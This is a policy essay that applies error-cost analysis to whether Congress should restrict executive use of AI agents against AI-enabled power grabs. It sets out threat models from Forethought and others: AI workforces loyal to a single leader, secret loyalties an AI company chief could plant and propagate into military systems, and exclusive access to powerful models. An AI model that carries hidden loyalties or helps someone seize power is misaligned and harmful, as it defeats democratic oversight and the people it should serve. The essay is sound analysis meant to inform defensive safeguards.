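# Error costs and no-regret measures against AI-enabled power grabs

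## The choice between acting early and acting late

In an AI-enabled power grab, a person or small group relies on AI to seize control of a state or society, or to entrench their control illegitimately. Researchers disagree about when AI will be capable enough for this, or whether it ever will be, and legislatures have to make law in the meantime. AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little human supervision, are entering government work, and later ones could replace officials and soldiers outright. At the end of 2026, the United States Congress faces a choice between restricting the executive's use of these agents now, in the yearly defence bill, and waiting until the dangers are clearer.

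Some restrictions on military AI have already been drafted. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft on 10 June that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon's directive already contains that phrase but doesn't clearly define it. The draft is more specific. It would require that human operators be able to supervise a weapon, interrupt it and take manual control, and that the military keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. However, the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and its protections against domestic surveillance are vaguer than those in rival Democratic bills. Even less has been written for civilian uses.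 Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, found no federal statute that defines which uses of AI are permissible.

The bill has moved slowly. The House barely passed its version in July, and Senate Democrats blocked theirs the same month in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) noted in mid-November that Congress still had to negotiate a final text. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers circulating possible additions on chip exports. If the AI provisions lapse, the choice passes to a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New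 Congress* (2026) expects the new Congress to press for AI laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

### How a small group could take over a state

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, distinguishes two kinds of coup in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers send units to seize key buildings and declare that they have won. In an executive coup, the plotter already holds office and gradually removes the checks on that office, filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century to authoritarian rule by 2020. The definition above covers both kinds, as well as an attempt by the head of an AI company, who starts with no public office.

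Plotters have always needed other people's help. Davidson follows Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* in treating a military coup as a struggle over expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a tenth of an army can prevail if everyone else believes the outcome is already decided. But the people plotters depend on can also refuse to help. After one coup in Ghana, discontent was so widespread that the officers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. A president who wants to break the constitution has to find justifications that supporters will accept, and in the United States he also has to contend with soldiers who strongly oppose breaking the law.

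Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of people whose refusal to cooperate can hinder a power grab. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and name three risk factors.

An AI workforce is loyal to a single leader if it carries out that person's instructions even when law or custom conflicts with them. In the Forethought report's military example, officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a stand-off with a rival power, and engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for cases where the two conflict. The robots would then obey some unlawful orders, even if nobody was plotting when the army bought them. Davidson told AXRP that under current law it might be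 completely legal to program such robots to follow the commander in chief.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the greatest danger comes from the leaders of AI companies. A chief executive could order the company's internal AI systems to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until a compromised system reached the military. There is less evidence for this factor. Researchers have trained models that conceal their aims, but Davidson and his co-authors judged in April 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. They expect this to get easier once AI does most of the research and few people are left to notice. Detection will improve too, and they do not claim to know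 whether it will improve faster than concealment.

The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, which doesn't require any AI inside the government. A few people who alone command the best AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Access could narrow because rising costs drive out competitors, or because a government merges the leading projects into one. It could also narrow within a company, once AI does the engineering and only the executives still use the strongest models. For now, several companies compete. Felt and Pan list Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as suppliers of frontier systems to federal agencies. That competition makes it harder for one company to gain a large lead, but it doesn't stop an executive from keeping a stronger model for private use.

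Congressional limits on how the executive uses AI would directly address open loyalty to a leader. They would address hidden loyalty to the extent that the government tests the AI systems it buys, but would do very little about exclusive access inside a private company.

### Why faithful obedience is not enough

Much research on AI safety concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goal that people intend for it. Solving that problem would not settle whose goal the system pursues. Forethought argues that people could align AI systems to one person as readily as to the good of society. A perfectly obedient AI army would help someone plotting to seize power, because it would lack the human reluctance to follow illegal orders that has been a check on rulers throughout history.

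Training AI systems to put the law above the leader helps, but the requirement is hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what is lawful, and a system may lack the context to judge. Commanders may not trust a machine that refuses orders. A leader with good AI advice could also draft justifications that the military's systems would accept. Davidson told AXRP that if 10 per cent of a force were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent defaulted to inaction in a crisis, the 10 per cent would be enough. A seemingly cautious rule of "when in doubt, do nothing" could therefore let the plotter win.

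### Two ways to be wrong

A legislature makes an early error if it adopts a safeguard that proves unneeded, badly aimed or harmful. It makes a late error if it lacks a safeguard when someone attempts a power grab.

A law passed early can still fail to prevent the late error if it addresses the wrong danger. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser write that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the pressure vessels, which exploded. Congress could similarly regulate armed robots with care while a president entrenched himself by surveillance of his opponents, the area where the Senate draft is loosest. It would then have made both errors at once, because it would have taken on the burden of one safeguard while lacking the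 one it needed.

Even well-aimed safeguards impose burdens. In October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning to have a person check or approve what an AI system does. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rojas would instead give agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. In a department like his, a law requiring human approval of every AI action would either stop the work or turn approval into a formality. At the same event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection defended keeping humans in the loop. Rojas's remark shows the burden an early safeguard would impose, but it also shows budget cuts removing people from decisions without anyone plotting to do so.

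Whether it is worse to act too early or too late depends on how likely a power grab is and whether anyone could reverse one. People who accept all the preceding points still disagree about when to act.

### Acting before the window closes, or waiting for the fog to lift

Forethought holds that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup, and that "preparation needs to start today". The argument assumes a limited window in which a legislature can still adopt and enforce a safeguard. Powerful people have reason to accept limits now, while none of them knows who will gain the advantage. A war or pandemic could rush AI into service with little scrutiny. And if AI speeds up its own development, the dangerous capabilities may all arrive around the same time, with little warning. Davidson and his co-authors concede that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove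 many of the safeguards. Adopting a safeguard early is therefore most valuable when it is hard to remove.

Others press for early action on more ordinary grounds. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for limits in this year's defence bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health, quoted by Will, said that building his agency's AI governance later instead of now would be "like herding cats".

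Some opponents of early regulation argue that governments should wait until they understand the problems that AI causes. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, who reject this argument, attribute it in The Regulatory Review especially to Silicon Valley libertarians. The American government has lately resisted binding rules too, partly for other reasons. At talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November, nearly 100 states wanted swift, binding rules, while the United States proposed five more years of work towards a nonbinding instrument, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that draws on press reports. At home, Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. Critics of stricter controls warn of lost competitiveness, The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development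 pause and superintelligence ban* reported. This is a separate argument from waiting to learn, because people who fear falling behind a rival will still object to rules once the problems are understood. Those who do want to wait until governments know more should be willing to say what evidence would be enough.

The argument for waiting until we know more is stronger than its critics allow. Forethought itself states that AI would need capabilities far beyond today's before it notably increased the risk of coups. If that is right, lawmakers writing a rule now have to guess what systems it will govern. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser answer that a legislature can pass a rule and revise it as it learns. But they admit that agreement is hard to win and that rules tend to persist once passed, which weakens their answer. The answer is weaker still for power grabs, because a successful one could leave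 the legislature unable to revise the rule.

### How far government use has gone

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes the main count of AI uses in the federal government. The inventory it published on 14 April lists 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 1,757 for 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) put the number deployed or piloted at 1,818. Felt and Pan count 445 as high-impact, which means they must meet minimum risk-management standards.

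Some of that growth is an artefact. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) puts the rise at 70 per cent instead of 105, which implies an earlier total of about 2,100. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution whether agencies were using more AI or reporting it better, she said it was probably both, and that the sharp growth of NASA's list also contributed. The count is also too low in one respect, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) let agencies group together uses that rely on off-the-shelf commercial products and exempted the Department of Defense from the reporting deadline. The inventory is therefore a poor guide to AI use in the armed forces, where a power grab would matter most.

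Most of what is known about the military concerns its intentions. Felt and Pan report that the Pentagon launched a strategy in January to bring AI agents into its operations. Its budget request includes $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. People still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, according to press reports relayed by Banner and Backbone.

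Civilian agents also assist officials more than they replace them, and the state is still far from able to do without its officials. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) cites a survey in which 53 per cent of federal technology executives were exploring or piloting agents and 15 per cent had already implemented them. ServiceNow, a software vendor, paid for the survey, so the figures may be too high. At the Food and Drug Administration, agents help staff review products before they reach the market. At the tax service, they process requests, and Salesforce, which supplies them, has given assurances that they will not disburse funds or make final decisions.

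Cyber offence is among the capabilities that Forethought worries about. In May Anthropic demonstrated its model Mythos live to members of the House homeland security committee, to show how advanced AI can uncover software flaws. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the demonstration and a November bill that would let agencies see which AI agents run on their networks, restrict the agents' access and shut them off. Finding flaws falls short of taking over an army's systems, but such an attack would need that skill, which AI already has.

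The newest evidence on the pace of adoption offers some support for waiting. In November, Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor, said he expected federal use of AI to slow over the next eight to ten months as introductory discounts expire, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. That could give the new Congress most of its first year to study the problem while civilian use grows slowly. However, Thomas was talking about the cost of tools that agencies already use, and a president determined to acquire loyal systems could still find the money.

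## Weighing the cost of two kinds of error

Whether the new Congress can safely spend its first year studying the problem depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Each safeguard has four possible outcomes, because Congress either adopts it or doesn't, and the threat of a power grab is either real or not.

| | No power grab threatens | A power grab threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Congress adopts the safeguard | Early error: it pays C for nothing | It pays C and avoids part of the loss L |
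| Congress goes without | No cost | Late error: the country bears the whole loss L |

C stands for everything the safeguard costs, including slower work and useful AI projects that agencies abandon. L is the loss from a power grab. Let p be the chance of a power grab if Congress goes without the safeguard, and e the share of that risk that the safeguard removes. Going without then costs p × L on average. Adopting the safeguard costs C for certain, plus p × (1 − e) × L for the power grabs that succeed anyway. Adopting is the cheaper choice, and Congress should act, if

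p × e × L > C

The threshold probability is the value of p at which the two sides are equal, which is C ÷ (e × L).

Suppose that L is 100 and e is 0.3. A safeguard would have that e if half the risk came from the executive and half from AI companies, and it stopped 60 per cent of the executive attempts and none of the corporate ones. If the safeguard costs 1, the threshold probability is 1 ÷ 30, or 3.3 per cent. If it costs 20, the threshold is 67 per cent, and Congress should adopt it only if it thinks a power grab is at least that likely. Two senators who agree about the danger can therefore vote differently on a clause of the defence bill if one expects it to cost 1 and the other expects 20.

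A badly aimed safeguard has an e of zero, so no value of p or L can justify it. Even a well-aimed one may have a lower e than its drafters expect. Forethought concedes that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many safeguards, so a safeguard may work worst against the people most likely to attempt a power grab.

### Safeguards that add to the danger

Some safeguards could make a power grab more likely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that premature or poorly designed rules can favour established companies over startups. Barriers to open-source development, in which developers publish their models for anyone to use, can leave power with a few leading laboratories. Exclusive access to powerful AI is one of Forethought's three risk factors, so a rule meant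 to restrict dangerous systems to responsible groups could increase the risk because fewer groups would have access.

Merging the leading AI projects under the government is a harder case, because it could reduce the risk of a coup or add to it, depending on the design. Davidson told AXRP that a central project could lower the risk if its designers set out to do so, mainly because so little constrains AI companies or the executive at present. He thought that several separate projects, all subject to rules on transparency and safety, would probably lower it further. The interviewer worried about a project that would put advanced AI, the military and the presidency under one person's control.

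Davidson drew a more useful distinction in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a rebroadcast of his interview with the Future of Life Institute. Broad limits on what anyone may do with an AI system can block a coup without helping anyone carry one out, but making the system loyal to the head of state gives that person a means of seizing power. Measures that bind everyone should therefore add less danger than measures that put someone in charge.

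Call h the amount by which a safeguard raises the chance of a power grab. With the safeguard in place, that chance is p × (1 − e) + h, and the rule becomes

(p × e − h) × L > C

If p = 5 per cent, e = 0.3 and h = 2 per cent, the safeguard removes 1.5 percentage points of risk and adds 2, so the chance of a power grab rises from 5 per cent to 5.5 per cent. The safeguard does harm however large L is, and the harm grows with L.

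The threshold probability is now (C ÷ L + h) ÷ e. With e still at 0.3, it takes these values:

| Loss L | C = 1, h = 0 | C = 20, h = 0 | C = 1, h = 2% | C = 20, h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 67% | 10% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.67% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.007% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

As the loss grows, the cost of the safeguard matters less. If h is zero, the threshold falls towards zero, and even an expensive measure becomes worthwhile at tiny probabilities. If h is 2 per cent, the threshold falls towards 6.7 per cent (h ÷ e) and no further. So even someone who believes that a power grab would be the worst event in American history has to show that the safeguard removes more risk than it adds, and they have more reason than anyone else to check.

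### Easterbrook's case for leaving monopolies alone

Antitrust lawyers have argued over a similar calculation since the 1970s. A court makes a false positive when it condemns conduct that did not harm competition, and a false negative when it excuses conduct that did. The aim of error-cost analysis is to find the legal rule that minimizes the total cost of both mistakes and the legal process. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, credits Richard Posner with first using the method in law and economics, and Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick with bringing it into mainstream antitrust scholarship in 1979. Antitrust writers usually cite a later article, Frank Easterbrook's *Limits of Antitrust* (1984).

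Easterbrook argued that courts should leave business alone when in doubt, because wrongly condemning a useful practice is a longer-lasting mistake than wrongly tolerating a monopoly. When a monopolist raises its prices, the high prices attract rivals, and competition eventually returns. But a ruling against a useful practice becomes a precedent, so other firms have to give up the practice too.

*The Easterbrook Theorem*, a sympathetic article in the Yale Law Journal, attributes to Easterbrook the view that competitors drawn by monopoly profits limit the damage from a tolerated monopoly better than the legal system limits the damage from a wrong ruling. The article points out that he never held that markets correct themselves perfectly. He admitted that the correction could take a long time, and thought that the purpose of antitrust was to speed it up.

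Richard Markovits published a reply, *The Limits to Simplifying Antitrust* (1984), in the same volume of the Texas Law Review. Three decades later, Baker set out the objections at length. He argues that decision theory is neutral and that other scholars have used it to defend stricter enforcement. He objects that antitrust conservatives apply it with mistaken assumptions, which overstate the cost of intervening and understate the cost of holding back.

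The main assumption is that new rivals will enter quickly and strongly enough to check a monopolist. Baker accepts this where entry is easy, but it doesn't follow that the same is usually true in the concentrated markets that antitrust courts deal with. Economists once argued that airlines could hold down one another's fares because a carrier can move its aircraft to any route where fares rise. Those who had developed the theory later conceded that the airline industry did not fit it well. In other industries, dominant firms have held their positions for decades, and the convicted cartels in one sample lasted more than eight years on average.

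Monopolists also obstruct the rivals who are supposed to correct them. Microsoft protected its Windows operating system by excluding competing browsers and the Java programming language, which might have made it easier to do without Windows. The Lorain Journal, a newspaper, did the same to a rival that used radio, then a new technology. Easterbrook's remedy depends on newcomers entering the market, and in these cases the incumbent had the means and the motive to keep them out.

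Wrong rulings are also less permanent than Easterbrook supposed. Courts narrow or overrule bad precedents, and *Antitrust Error* (Devlin and Jacobs, 2010) observes that firms can often find ways around them in the meantime.

Baker also warns that a count of errors has to include people who never come before a court, which applies to both C and e. If the penalty for parking in front of a fire hydrant were savage, everyone would comply, so there would be no trials and no wrongful convictions. But a doctor hurrying to a dying patient would also keep clear of the hydrant. An AI rule that no agency ever breaks could likewise do harm, if agencies drop useful projects for fear of breaking it. It could also be working well, if it has deterred an official who would otherwise have misused the system. A year without violations would give Congress very little evidence of which of these had happened.

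### Whether political power corrects itself

In Easterbrook's account, monopoly tends to correct itself because the more a monopolist overcharges, the more a rival can earn by undercutting it. Bad government also creates opposition, but opponents of a regime have no such reward and may go to prison. A ruler who controls the police and the courts can also do far more to keep challengers out than Microsoft could. Baker's argument that dominant firms can exclude rivals therefore applies better to politics than Easterbrook's expectation that rivals will succeed.

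Political power is partly self-correcting because rulers need other people. That dependence undid the coup in Ghana. Davidson told Cognitive Revolution that even dictators have to compromise and share some power, because there is always a threat of revolt. He expects this constraint to last as long as AI only assists officials and soldiers, and to end once AI can replace them completely.

Elections, the other correction, may come too late. Davidson expects the danger of an AI-enabled coup to appear and be settled, one way or the other, within four years, possibly with no election in between. He acknowledges that politicians would still adjust their behaviour with the next election in mind, but that election does much less to restrain a president who plans to avoid it.

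Easterbrook's presumption therefore fits poorly in the cases that worry Forethought. In those cases, the tolerated wrong may destroy the means of correcting it, whereas an elected legislature can at least try to amend a bad law. How far the presumption reverses depends on how completely AI can replace people. A reader who expects armies and ministries to keep needing human staff should think that a failed democracy could still recover, and should therefore set L lower. Whichever mistake is harder to undo, that is no reason to adopt a safeguard whose h exceeds p × e.

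### The argument from unequal costs

A common argument in AI policy is that governments should prepare for powerful AI soon, because being unprepared would cost more than preparing too early. This is the opposite of Easterbrook's argument. Sarma and colleagues present both sides of the debate. They discuss the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but they do not address power grabs specifically. Large language models did most of the drafting, while researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The paper is a useful summary of the debate but adds no new measurement of either cost.

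The case for preparing early is that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and a government is not ready, companies could release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, systems could fail where lives depend on them, and its country could fall behind rivals with a more coherent strategy. If the technology arrives only in 2050, the apparent cost of having started in the 2020s is some early spending on technical staff, monitoring and ways of testing AI systems, all of which the government would have a use for anyway.

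The first objection to precaution is that resources spent on a speculative danger are not available for present ones. Rules may also cripple AI tools that people use for defence, and they discourage research. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Such harms are diffuse and delayed, so they are easy to underweight next to a vivid catastrophe. Taken to extremes, the argument for precaution can justify almost any safeguard, because its defenders can always point to a disaster that the safeguard might prevent.

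The two cases are largely about different measures, so both could be right. People who favour early preparation have in mind testing and monitoring, where C is modest and h is probably close to zero. Their critics have in mind restrictions on development, where C may be large and h may well be positive. Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for actions that are valuable in many possible futures. On security they go further and advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, but the early spending they defend there is on testing systems, where C is modest.

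The objection that the argument proves too much is correct but limited, and the table of thresholds quantifies it. With a loss of a million and no h, a safeguard costing 20 is worth adopting if the chance of a power grab exceeds one in 15,000. No forecaster can tell one in 15,000 from one in a million, so the rule would approve nearly every proposed measure, including measures that contradict each other. For example, a large L seems to equally support placing the leading AI projects under the government, to prevent a coup by a company, and keeping the government away from them, to prevent a coup by the president.

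The asymmetry may still be real. A successful power grab might do thousands of times more harm than a record-keeping rule. But the same potential harm is a reason to adopt every safeguard on the list, so it can't help Congress choose among them. Congress has to compare how much risk each one removes and how much it adds. It also has to count the other safeguards it gives up, because legislators have limited time and political support, and a committee that uses both on a weak measure may have none left for a better one.

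### How likely a power grab is

Davidson has estimated p in two interviews. He told AXRP that he would give the United States a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup, and called the figure "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI, that little would constrain their chief executives, and that some of those executives would want more influence. He was less sure that an executive would go as far as ordering a secret loyalty before the world had put checks in place, or that such a loyalty could be made to spread reliably through military systems. He gave each of these two steps about a 40 per cent chance.

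Two steps at 40 per cent each multiply to 16 per cent, which Davidson treated as roughly 10. While explaining the figure, and without any new evidence, he began to think it was too low, because a coup could come from a company or from the executive and the two chances might need adding together. If each route carried an independent risk of 10 per cent, the total would be 19 per cent, nearly double his estimate.

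In the second interview, with Cognitive Revolution, Davidson put the chance at around 10 per cent over the next 30 years in the United States, against about 2 per cent on existing political trends without AI. Mature democracies have rarely suffered military coups, but Hungary has recently moved in the same direction as Venezuela. His estimate is higher with AI because he expects AI to improve quickly while neither AI companies nor the president face effective limits. Asked about the next five years, he said there was a risk but gave no number.

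In the formula, p is the chance of a power grab if governments don't impose checks. Davidson's 10 per cent forecast in the AXRP interview allowed for the possibility that governments would recognise the danger and impose checks in time. By his own reasoning, Congress should therefore use a figure higher than 10 per cent.

C must also cover the same period as p, so if p covers 30 years, C must too. A safeguard that costs 1 in total has a threshold of 3.3 per cent when L is 100, and Davidson's estimate is well above that. A safeguard that costs 1 every year costs 30 over the whole period, which raises the threshold to 100 per cent, so it isn't justified even if a power grab is nearly certain. If L is 10,000, the threshold for the same safeguard drops to 1 per cent, and it is justified again on Davidson's estimate. Leaving out the period when quoting a probability or a cost can therefore reverse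 the answer.

The numbers also rest on very little evidence. Forecasters improve by checking how their past forecasts turned out, and Sarma and colleagues observe that nobody can do this for AGI because it hasn't arrived. People who predict next year's AI test scores well may be poor judges of events decades away. Technical experts don't necessarily do better than anyone else. An analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which Sarma and colleagues cite, compared 95 predictions of when AI would reach various goals and found experts' predictions indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Forecasts of a power grab are even less reliable, because they depend on when the technology arrives and on what a few powerful people decide to do with it.

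Even the first of those steps can change the estimate greatly. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Davidson's gravest scenarios require AI to have taken over the work of soldiers and officials, which is closer to the second description. The danger would arise well within his 30 years on the first forecast but long after them on the second. Other forecasts have since moved much earlier, and Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. They regard the shift as a real signal but any particular date as unreliable.

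A rough estimate of p is enough to decide some cases. Suppose that L is 10,000 and that a safeguard costs 20 over 30 years and adds no danger. Its threshold is 0.67 per cent. Davidson's figures of 2 per cent without AI and 10 per cent with it are both above that, so the decision is the same whichever one Congress uses. If the same safeguard raises the chance of a power grab by 2 percentage points, the threshold rises to 7.3 per cent, which is between the two figures. Congress would then do better to find out whether the safeguard really has that effect, by asking who would control it and what they could do with it, than to commission another forecast of p.

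## How far each mistake can be undone

L matters as much as p, and it depends mostly on how long a power grab would last. On the scale above, L might be 100 for a dictatorship that falls after five years and a million for one that never falls. A power grab would not necessarily last forever, and Congress could not always repeal a bad safeguard at will, though people who want Congress to act early tend to assume both.

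### Why a power grab might be permanent

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a dictatorship could become permanent if loyal AI ended the dictator's dependence on other people, which Davidson describes. The dictator could then police the country with drones and robots, and have AI search surveillance data for dissenters.

That would get him through the next uprising. To last for generations, a regime also needs forces whose loyalty never changes, which humans can't promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. They compare this to constitutions and scriptures, which help institutions survive for centuries because people can copy a text exactly. A saved model could be more rigid than a constitution, because judges can reinterpret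 a text, while a copied model would keep applying the text in the same way.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that plotters could seize a country or an AI company with AI systems of intermediate ability. The plotters would then control any far more capable AI that came later, and would have no reason to let it help people take their country back.

Foreign competitors might be unable to catch up either. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy that grows faster than exponentially, so that its size at time t is e^(t^n), with n greater than 1. A country that is ahead by c on the same curve is larger than its rival by a factor of

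e^((t + c)^n − t^n)

With n = 2 and c = 1, the leader's economy is 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. With n = 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, the factor stays at 2.7. Fast growth therefore doesn't put a leader out of reach unless the growth rate keeps rising until the gap becomes decisive.

### Rivals, splits and unfinished takeovers

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a world government might last especially long, partly because no other state would compete with it. After a coup in one country, the new regime would still face other states. Foreign armies have restored democracies before, as the Allies did in the Netherlands at the end of the Second World War. It is hard to imagine anyone doing the same for a nuclear-armed United States, and some of its strongest rivals are autocracies that wouldn't want to. Rival states are more likely to stop a dictatorship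 there from spreading than to free the people living under it.

Plotters may also fall out with each other. If an AI system obeys only one person, a president and the company chief who helped him would each want to be that person, and who it should obey comes into question again when the ruler dies. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Argentina had three military coups in quick succession in 1943 and held relatively competitive elections three years later. But a quarrel can just as well end with a different dictator, so splits make a power grab less likely to be permanent but don't make democracy the likely result.

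A takeover may also remain unfinished for years. In September 2025, Dean Ball, the lead writer on the White House's AI Action Plan, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that connecting all the military's equipment through common software would take 15 to 20 years or more, even if it worked. Some of the navy's nuclear submarines are not due to retire until the 2050s. Wiblin pointed out that a government could hand over the decisions without replacing the submarines. Ball agreed, but doubted that it would.

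If Ball is right about the pace, a president could seize power in the 2030s and still need submarine crews, who could refuse his orders. The claim that plotters need only intermediate AI also suggests that the new regime might still need people, because AI of that kind might not yet be able to replace everyone. The regime would depend on people for some years, and during that time it would resemble the autocracies that political scientists already study.

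### How often countries recover

V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries on electoral democracy from 0 to 1. Nord and colleagues searched these scores for declines followed by recoveries. They counted a decline if it began with a fall of at least 0.01 in a year and came to at least 0.10 in total, and applied the same thresholds to recoveries. They treated a decline and a recovery as a single "democratic turnaround" if the recovery began within five years of the end of the decline. They admit that the five-year limit is arbitrary, but most countries hold an election in that time.

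The study counted 204 finished declines in democracy between 1900 and 2022, of which 98 (48 per cent) turned around. After 93 per cent of the turnarounds, the country was about as democratic as before the decline, or more so. Of the 46 finished declines since the mid-1990s, 32 (70 per cent) turned around. But another 40 declines were still under way at the end of 2022. If all 40 belong with the recent group and none turns around, the recent share drops to 37 per cent.

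A democracy in decline usually recovers quickly or not at all. V-Dem's January 2025 policy brief, *U-turns*, finds that democracy broke down in about 80 per cent of the declines that began in democracies since 1900. Roughly half of the countries where it broke down recovered soon afterwards. Countries that reversed a decline did so, on average, within about five years of its start. After ten years reversal becomes "close to impossible", with Bolivia the only possible exception. The brief adds that legislatures can do very little to halt a decline once it has begun, which is a reason for Congress to act beforehand.

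Recent democratic recoveries have not lasted. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) re-examined V-Dem's turnarounds. In 36 of the 68 cases where a country returned to roughly its earlier score, it was not a democracy at either the start or the end. Among countries that returned to democracy before 1994, about 82 per cent stayed at that level for at least five years. Since 1994, only Malawi and Mali have stayed there that long, and both had ceased to be democracies by the sixth year.

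In *Alarm or Caution?*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Somer and McCoy (2026) reach a similar result by a different method. They list 25 countries where democracy has eroded under elected governments since 1990. Four have regained their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. Scholars disagree even about Sri Lanka. Bianchi and colleagues cite it as a recovery that the old president's loyalists obstructed from inside the state.

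The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, so 46 per cent of attempts failed. A coup can also count as successful without lasting long. Powell and Thyne, who maintain another widely used list, require only that the plotters hold power for seven days.

Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found in *Coups and Democracy* that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 led to durable rule. Competitive elections followed most later coups, and in two-thirds of the countries they came within five years, according to The Monkey Cage (2012), a political science blog. Marinov and Goemans credit international pressure, because the countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold elections. In March 2012 the blog cited their work as grounds for optimism about Mali, which relied on such aid and had just had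 a coup. Mali did return to democracy, and Bianchi and colleagues count it as one of the two recoveries that lasted five years, but it had two more coups in 2020 and 2021.

### Why the record may not carry over

On these figures, countries that lose their democracy often regain it, though they may soon lose it again. AI could make recovery harder, because nearly every route that V-Dem describes depends on what people choose to do. Officials obey a court that blocks a decree, opposition parties unite and win an honestly counted election, or crowds protest and the police hold back. A regime with loyal AI might not need the cooperation of officials or police, and good surveillance could help it find organisers before they act. Some autocrats have also lost power through their own mistakes, such as calling a referendum that they wrongly expected to win. Good AI advice would make such mistakes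 rarer. The foreign pressure that helped after coups would have little effect on the United States, which doesn't depend on foreign aid.

The reasons why recoveries fail may carry over to AI-enabled power grabs better than the reasons why they succeed. Bianchi and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the loyalists and laws that an autocrat leaves behind. In Poland, the former ruling party had packed the Constitutional Tribunal, which then obstructed the next government's attempts to make the media less political. A new government might find loyal AI easier to deal with than loyal judges, because it could retrain the systems or switch them off. But it might prefer to keep them, since governments that replace autocrats often hold on to the powers they inherit, and a bureaucracy that always obeys would be among the most tempting.

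The record is therefore a reasonable guide to a power grab in the next few years, while a regime would still need people, but a poor one to a fully automated state, because none has existed.

### How long premature rules last

Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent, yet he opposes ambitious rules now. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told Wiblin. His main example is open-source AI. Ball regards a $50 trillion AI company as a serious problem, and early rules could stifle open-source development before anyone knew how useful it was as a check on such companies. Society might then be stuck with the concentration of power it had hoped to prevent. Ball concedes that open source could turn out to be terrible. He thinks nobody yet knows whether AI companies will resemble utilities or Standard Oil, so governments should take only small steps.

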